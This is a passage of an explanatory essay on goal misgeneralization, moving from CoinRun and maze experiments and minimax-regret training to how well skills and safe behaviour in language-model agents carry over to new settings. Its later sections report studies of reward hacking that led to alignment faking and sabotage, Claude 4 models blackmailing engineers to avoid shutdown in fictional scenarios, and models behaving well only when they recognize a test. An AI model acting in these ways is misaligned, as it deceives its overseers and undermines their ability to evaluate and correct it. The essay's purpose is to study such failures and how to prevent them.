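Rajcic and Søgaard object that looking inside a network doesn't remove the problem of telling a goal from a more detailed version of it. But it can help tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. The researchers therefore decoded a map of the grid from a language model's internal activity and checked the model's moves against both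 that map and the real one. The right repair for the robot that walks to the brightest wall would depend on whether its belief or its goal is wrong. A better camera might solve the problem if the robot mistakes a lamp for the charging dock, but if it is seeking brightness, a better camera would only make it more effective at reaching the brightest wall.

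## How much of the right variety does it take to teach the intended goal?

Training can correct a robot that seeks the brightest wall instead of its dock if some training rooms have the dock away from that wall. Such a room is a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. These levels can be hard to think of and build, so it matters how many an agent needs and how much they must differ from the other training levels.

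### Coins are easier than cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was at a random position instead of at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it to the end much less often, and higher percentages helped further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment that varied how far the coin could move, rather than how often it moved. On average over ten training runs, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

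The maze task required much more variety. During training, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere in a region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is surprising because "go to the corner" soon becomes a poor rule. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 25 squares, it is in the corner only 4% of the time.

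A likely explanation is that moving the cheese around the region rules out "go to the corner" but not "go to the top right, then look for the cheese". Mazes with the cheese off the corner square distinguish the intended goal from the first rule but not from the second, so the number of distinguishing levels in a training set depends on which proxy one considers.

A rule of running to the last fifth of the level and then looking for the coin would have fitted the CoinRun levels just as well, but the agents didn't learn it. One possible reason is that CoinRun shows only the part of the level around the player, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin near the start. The maze agent, by contrast, sees the whole maze, so it can tell which part is the top right.

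### What a good average allows

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough when training maximizes average return. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and use four quantities:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share in deployment.
- C measures how strongly they distinguish. On each of them, some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal.
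- ε is how far below the best possible average training may stop.

The first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training average but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% of levels, because the best way to pursue the proxy on those levels is also the best way to pursue the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is low enough for training to stop. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.8 on average.

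The theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, but not that it will. The same arithmetic gives a rough minimum for α. If a proxy-seeking policy loses L on each distinguishing level, its average loss is αL, so it no longer qualifies once α exceeds ε/L. The table shows this for a policy that loses 0.9 on each distinguishing level, with ε still at 0.02:

| Distinguishing levels in training | Average loss | Good enough on average? | Largest regret |
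|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.009 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.09 | No | 0.9 |

The last column shows why the second theorem favours minimizing the largest regret. The rarer a distinguishing level is, the less it reduces the average, but the policy's regret on that level stays at 0.9. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be the best on every level, so the largest regret can be as low as zero. A policy whose largest regret is at most 0.02 then loses at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within 0.02 of the best on every mixture must have a largest regret within 0.02 of the minimum.

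The guarantee holds only if the deployment levels lie within the space that the adversary searches and the adversary finds the level with the highest regret. If the level it finds can fall short of the highest regret by 0.05, the possible loss rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

The agent must also be able to tell the levels apart. If the space includes the two identical-looking T-shaped mazes and returns are scaled between 0 and 1, every policy has a maximum regret of at least 0.5. The guarantee then allows a loss of 0.52 in deployment, even if every maze there is easy to recognize. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that training in rounds, as Beukman and colleagues do, could address this.

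### Rare levels in three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small mazes for a simulated mouse. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, but the distinguishing levels put it at a random position. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, but the distinguishing levels separated the two. Reaching the dish ended the episode whether or not the cheese was there. In the third, the mouse spent keys to open chests. There were usually 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

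They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, also tried 0% and 100%, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share was large enough:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |
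| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

These agents kept their skills. They still did well on ordinary levels. On levels that distinguished the intended goal from other goals, they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

The team also tried prioritized level replay and ACCEL, two methods that select levels by regret. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

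With 1% distinguishing levels in the corner maze, every regret-based method taught the mouse to find the cheese, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact regret did best, performing well in all three environments at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. This worked because a single distinguishing level with high regret stayed in the store, and editing produced many similar ones. However, maps of one agent's performance for each training setup showed that some agents still did badly at individual cheese positions.

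Exact regret was available only because an algorithm could solve these small mazes. The more practical version estimated regret as the highest return achieved on a level minus the agent's current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on the keys and chests task. Suppose a mouse hoards keys and opens one of three chests, earning about 1 when it could have earned nearly 3. If no earlier attempt on that level did better, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is almost 2, and the level looks useless for training. ACCEL did even worse than prioritized level replay here, apparently because it could edit levels, which gave the bad estimates more influence.

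Regret selection also failed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any. When edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the number of keys and chests, ACCEL worked even if the generator produced none. Those edits supplied the missing variety, so the result doesn't show that training can succeed without distinguishing levels.

An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest return did not help. In most runs on the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents failed even on ordinary mazes.

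### Why there is no fixed percentage

How many distinguishing levels an agent needs depends strongly on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish maze, the mouse observed a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When the team used only one grid for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made domain randomization much more likely to teach the wrong goal, but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The 1% figure for this maze therefore depends partly on using six grids.

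Longer training can partly make up for a small share of distinguishing levels, as the first theorem would suggest if more training brings the policy closer to the best average. With a 0.1% share in the dish maze, domain randomization gradually stopped teaching the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. A fair comparison should allow domain randomization more steps, because the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps.

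A training set can also contain too many distinguishing levels. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests.

Differences like these make it hard to apply a figure from one task to another. Armstrong and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still touches it on more than half of levels with randomly placed coins. When 2% of levels have random coins, ignoring the coin therefore loses less than 1% of the maximum average return, but this was enough to change what the agents learned. In the corner maze, a loss of up to 1% was not enough for domain randomization to teach the intended goal. The two experiments used different games and observations, so they don't show which difference was responsible.

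The timing of distinguishing levels may matter as well. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, the agents kept the first goal, partly because nothing in the second stage discouraged it. Brown and Young also trained agents in mazes with a second, unrewarded object. Their model of learning treats these mazes as a choice between the two objects, so training raises the value of the goal and lowers the value of the distractor. Even when fitted only to agents trained without distractors, the model predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors better than the alternative models did.

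In a simplified version of the model, the pressure against the distractor is proportional to p × q, where p is the chance that the agent goes to the goal and q is the chance that it goes to the distractor. The product is 0.25 when the agent picks each half the time, but only about 0.05 when it picks the distractor 95% of the time. If this is right, the agent learns less from each distinguishing level once it strongly favours the proxy, which is a reason to include such levels early.

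### Finding the levels and scoring them correctly

An important practical advantage of the regret-based methods is that the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is. The methods still require a space of levels that includes some where the proxy fails, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

Sometimes the cases missing from training occur later in an episode rather than in a different level. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that gained points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the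 problem because the agent then experienced a world without monsters, which it would rarely have encountered in additional 25-step episodes.

An agent can also create the distinguishing situation itself, sometimes too late to learn from it. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent learned continuously while chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped so poorly that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

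Conditions can change after deployment in ways that training did not cover. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. Examples of people choosing video calls would have distinguished the two goals, but the designers would have needed a reason to include them. The paper notes that many other conditions also stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war.

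The reward can be wrong in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose a programmer knows that the charging dock always stands against the brightest wall, and writes a reward that checks whether the robot has reached that wall. Moving the dock elsewhere would not teach the robot to seek it, because the program would still reward reaching the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may fail in such rare cases. The code-checking system that learns from an engineer's labels has the same problem.

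Armstrong and colleagues' method removes one of these requirements. Their CoinRun agent kept learning on levels with randomly placed coins, which distinguish the two candidate goals, but received no reward information there. The method still needed those levels, and a person had to choose between the goals.

### Asking for help

If designers can't supply distinguishing levels, an agent could instead ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with coins at random positions. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

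The team first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which move to make. They measured its uncertainty on ordinary training levels and used those measurements to set thresholds, so they could compare methods that asked equally often. Asking always beat playing alone, even when the agent asked very rarely.

However, the agent usually asked at the wrong time, after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. This is a general weakness of using uncertainty to detect a wrong goal, because an agent that competently pursues the proxy may be confident until the proxy fails.

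Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help when a program detected something unusual, either in the game's images or in the agent's internal representation of them. Both versions worked better than asking when uncertain, and the one using the internal representation was the better of the two. But asking at random moments worked about as well as these methods and clearly better than asking when uncertain, probably because many of the random requests came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

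To find out how much better an agent could do, the team trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on levels with randomly placed coins. Both did far better than every other method. The system that received the game's images asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and none without it. The system that received only the first agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

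Trinh and colleagues suggest that the original agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, and they used only the network's second-to-last layer, so earlier layers may still represent the coin. If they are right, no method that relies on that internal state can detect a misplaced coin, however well it measures uncertainty.

The experiment also made help unusually easy to get. The expert was always available, asking it carried no penalty, and it had already trained with randomly placed coins. In practice, a person would have to supply what the expert learned from that training. *YRC-Bench* (2025) extends this kind of test to other grid worlds, video games, and simulated robot tasks with language instructions, again with simulated experts.

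Another approach is to keep several policies that fit the training data and ask a person when the policies disagree. For example, a flight assistant that kept both the traveller's true preferences and the mistaken ones would ask before booking the night flight. *Goal Misgeneralization* warns that requiring every policy to agree may make a system too cautious, since almost any action will conflict with at least one of them. Weighting the policies by plausibility avoids this but makes the result depend heavily on the chosen weights.

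Training several copies of an agent may not produce useful disagreement either. A group of ten would have had only about a 2% chance of including one with the preference for white gems that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

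## Do the same failures appear in language models?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes, such as a search or a command, and returns the results as more text. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning in simulated shops, households and software projects. Several 2026 studies found that the agents' skills carried over poorly to environments they hadn't trained in, even though pretraining on huge amounts of text had given them a great deal of knowledge that the CoinRun agents, which started from scratch, didn't have.

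### How far skills carry over

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points out of 100 for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but scores in the other four rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

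The models generalized much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Transfer to a new environment depended on what it had in common with the training environment. Training on search questions raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for key details. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step but the shop doesn't, so Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list. But the smaller model's shopping score nearly doubled after the same training, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

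Adding a second training environment didn't reliably help. After training in the crafting game, the larger model scored 38.3 in the shop, but further training in the grid world cut its score to 23.0.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment usually made a model worse in others. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and four environments: the shop, the household, a simulated science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At first the model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, which left reinforcement learning with no signal, so they began with supervised training on expert demonstrations from the laboratory and the model's own attempts in the household and the shop. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, and all 12 success rates in the other environments fell.

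| Training environment | Average text per step (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Average loss in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| Shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Liu and colleagues link smaller losses in performance to richer state information (more for the agent to read at each step) and greater planning complexity. They estimate planning complexity from the length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The shop requires little planning, and the household gives the agent little to read. Realism didn't predict transfer, since training on the abstract puzzle reduced performance less than training on the household did.

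Four environments are too few to establish either link, and three of the four differ by only two steps in planning complexity. The team found evidence against a simpler explanation, that a model forgets more when it learns more. After twice as much training in Sokoban, the model had gained more there than it had in the household environment, but its average loss elsewhere was only 4.7 points.

To test the effect of richer information directly, the researchers added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall was blue, to about half of the training attempts. This lightly randomized what the model read. They made 15 comparisons in unseen environments, using two starting models. Success rose in 11, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The model ended up better than it had been before reinforcement learning in only one of the 15, so the added text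 mostly reduced the drop in performance that followed training. The text was also random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more text from that of more varied text.

Written reasoning made a bigger difference in some cases. A model trained in the household to act without first reasoning succeeded in the shop 1.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for one that reasoned. It still gained 51 points in the household, so a test there would have revealed little of the damage.

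### Varying the interface and the world

To discourage a model from depending on details such as a list of valid actions, designers can vary the harness, the software through which the model receives information and acts. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the feedback, the handling of earlier context and the working procedure. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appears together exactly twice. This balance prevents any two parts from always changing together. Shortcuts arose in the robot data that Xing and colleagues studied because factors did change together.

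With one of the two training algorithms, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a single harness averaged 31 points across three sets of tasks in unseen combinations, while the same model trained on all 18 harnesses averaged 41. The unseen combinations used only versions that had appeared somewhere in training, so Claude Code, a commercial harness outside the 243 combinations, was a harder test. On Claude Code, the model averaged 29 after training on one harness and 37 after training on all 18.

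He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of variety. They define loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fit

L = K D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the amount of one kind of data and L∞ is the loss that no amount of it removes. Doubling D multiplies the removable part by 2^(−α).

| What doubles | α | Fall in removable loss |
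|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures, such as different tools in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content only, such as a new issue in the same repository | 0.07 | 5% |

In a comparison that doesn't depend on the fitted curve, the team trained one agent on 64 variants of a single repository and another on eight variants of each of eight repositories, with the same computing budget. The success rate on unseen repositories was 18.0% for the first agent and 26.1% for the second. As in the example where the charging dock was always at the brightest wall, more environments helped much less when they all shared the same background. He et al. stand by the order of the exponents but not their exact values, which varied between models and domains.

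### Does safe behaviour transfer as well as skill?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks. They trained agents to imitate a teacher that either took account of risks or ignored them. One agent flew a simulated drone, and another was a language model that worked with customer records. The agents copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably less well.

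Their theory concerns linear control systems. It uses the Lipschitz constant, which here is the most that the best controller can change per unit of change in the task. They prove that, under technical conditions, this constant is higher, and can be arbitrarily higher, when the controller must also withstand disturbances.

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes each task, and an agent reuses the behaviour it learned on the nearest training task. Suppose also that its error is at most a constant times the distance to that training task. If the constant is 1, ten evenly spaced training tasks keep the error within 0.05. If the constant is 5, the agent needs 50 training tasks to stay within the same error. If three such numbers describe each task, and distance is the largest difference in any of them, the agent needs 1,000 training tasks when the constant is 1 and 125,000 when it is 5.

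Slutzky and colleagues infer that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest learning representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. But their experiments measure how closely an agent copies its teacher, so a larger error isn't necessarily more dangerous.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agentic tasks

An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), gives a direct example of good conduct that did not generalize beyond its training format. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in an unintended way, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. thezvi quotes the study's abstract and discusses its results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

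The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such exploits, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned with its developers' wishes and attempt sabotage while working as a coding agent.

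The model then received ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat-like evaluations but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. The rules "behave well" and "behave well in chat" require the same answer to every chat prompt, so more chat prompts would not have distinguished between them. According to the abstract, more diverse safety training was an effective remedy.

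Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. With the second remedy, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misconduct. The original fault was therefore in the reward, which reinforced cheating, and training variety mattered for the repair. thezvi adds that removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help, while making the exploits fail half the time roughly halved the effect.

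Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the first part of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models and programming-contest problems with exploitable tests (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the exploits. Only two learned to cheat when the descriptions were in synthetic training documents instead.

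Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the document-trained models that cheated, it averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% over six evaluations. One evaluation, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the highest average.

The synthetic documents also raised misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not reported. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from cheating during reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues changed the evaluations to remove false alarms and used different models and environments, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Their main experiments tested whether cheating leads to wider misconduct and do not establish whether chat-based safety training would have failed in the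 same way.

### What broader safety training changed

Anthropic found a similar gap in its released models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios where the model faced shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the environments used to train those models to be harmless were chats without tools. They conclude that this left gaps where the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including ones from science fiction about dangerous AI. In one sabotage test, misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

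A simple change to the training prompts substantially reduced misconduct in agentic tests. The team added descriptions of tools and varied the general instructions that precede a conversation. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were no use in answering them. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the absence of tools had been acting as a cue for safe behaviour.

The team also compared sets of example responses, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). These are the rates of misconduct in three agentic tests:

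| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals to misbehave, in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were ordinary chats in which the user had to decide what to do. They resembled the tests much less than the other examples did, but worked as well with a small fraction of the data. They also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment. Variety in the prompts can't explain this on its own, because misconduct stayed at 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

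*SIGMA* (2026) also reports that chat training can improve behaviour in agentic tasks. The method generates ethical dilemmas and scoring guides from a written specification of how a model should behave, then trains the model on single-exchange conversations. In agentic tests, average misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with supervised training and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning.

Chat-only training can therefore reduce agentic misconduct. The successful examples dealt with difficult ethical choices, whereas the unsuccessful training in MacDiarmid's study used standard chat-like prompts. That study also started with a model that had already learned to misbehave while cheating, which may be harder to undo. No experiment has varied these two factors separately.

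Safety training can also survive later training for another purpose. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on legitimate requests that carried a risk of harm. After further training to be more helpful, the agents kept 84% of their earlier safety gains.

### Training on stories about AI

Another way to broaden training is to change the text about AI that a model is trained on before it learns to act. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this by adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One model was trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that chose well, another on the same number about systems that chose badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then received the same reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

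The effect faded as the tests moved away from the documents:

| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar AI scenarios | The model that read about good choices did best, and the one that read about bad choices did worst |
| Chat | The two document-trained models usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the third |
| Agentic tasks | No significant difference between the three on average |

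In one chat test, the model trained on documents about an AI making bad choices behaved better than the one trained on documents about an AI making good choices. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AI did.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents that discussed Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems that followed them. A large set cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning. Quantity is unlikely to explain the difference from OpenAI's result, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Anthropic saw a significant improvement with only 14 million tokens of stories. The content may matter more, since Anthropic's documents explained a whole character and its reasons. But the two studies also used different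 models, later training and tests.

### When a model recognizes a test

The case for broadening safety training is that developers train models in different settings from those where people use them. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that current safety training concentrates on short interactions, which do little to shape behaviour over long ones. Examples of long tasks, tool use and high-stakes decisions would help shape that behaviour. They could also distinguish a general rule of good conduct from one that applies only in chat.

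Training examples of high-stakes dilemmas may look artificial because developers have to invent them. They can't wait for a model to gain real power over a company and then correct its mistakes. If every invented dilemma looks like a test, a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. Adding more dilemmas of the same kind could then teach the model to recognize tests.

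Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes none of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 20%. If it learns to recognize 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, just as it would after a real tenfold improvement, even though the model's behavior in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI lists as an open question whether training on documents might make models better at spotting evaluations instead of better behaved. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios close to their tests, misconduct in those tests fell, but a broader automated assessment showed no matching improvement. They warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a human in simulated deployments,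 after models had improved on the original blackmail tests.

This objection applies less to the advice examples, because they resembled neither the tests nor a situation in which the model itself could do harm. It still has some force, because the final measurements came from artificial scenarios. More realistic training material would help only if the model couldn't tell it from real use. Developers also need evaluations that differ in kind from the training examples, but each time they train on a failure that such an evaluation reveals, it becomes less useful as an independent check.

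### Where the comparison with game agents breaks

A CoinRun agent starts without any representation of a coin, so training has to create the intended goal as well as favour it over the alternatives. A language model learns concepts such as honesty, harm and obedience in pretraining, so a small set of safety training examples may be enough to strengthen them. This would explain how training on 3 million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas could change what a model did when it faced a dilemma itself.

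Pretraining also teaches the model concepts that nobody wants it to act on, such as the villainous AI of fiction, and gives actions a meaning beyond their reward. In MacDiarmid's study, giving the model permission to use the exploits changed what it learned from using them, even though the exploits still earned reward. Nothing comparable happens in CoinRun, because the agent doesn't infer what sort of character it is from touching a coin.

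Designers also have no list of parameters that covers the situations a language model might encounter. In a simulator, they can widen a range of friction values or move a piece of cheese to every square of a maze. Bai's five harness parts and He's distinction between worlds and tasks are only two possible ways to define variety. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, note that research on how to measure the diversity of environments is still sparse. Such measures are needed in practice because software can now write training environments cheaply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, reports that the gains from adding more environments level off quickly if they aren't diverse.

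Without a defined space of situations, a developer can't calculate what share of situations the training covers. Selecting situations by regret would also need a reliable reward, but the reward for a model's conduct usually comes from a person or another model, whose judgement may fail in unfamiliar cases. Developers can still vary one cue at a time, as Anthropic did with the unused tools, but this only tests cues they already suspect.
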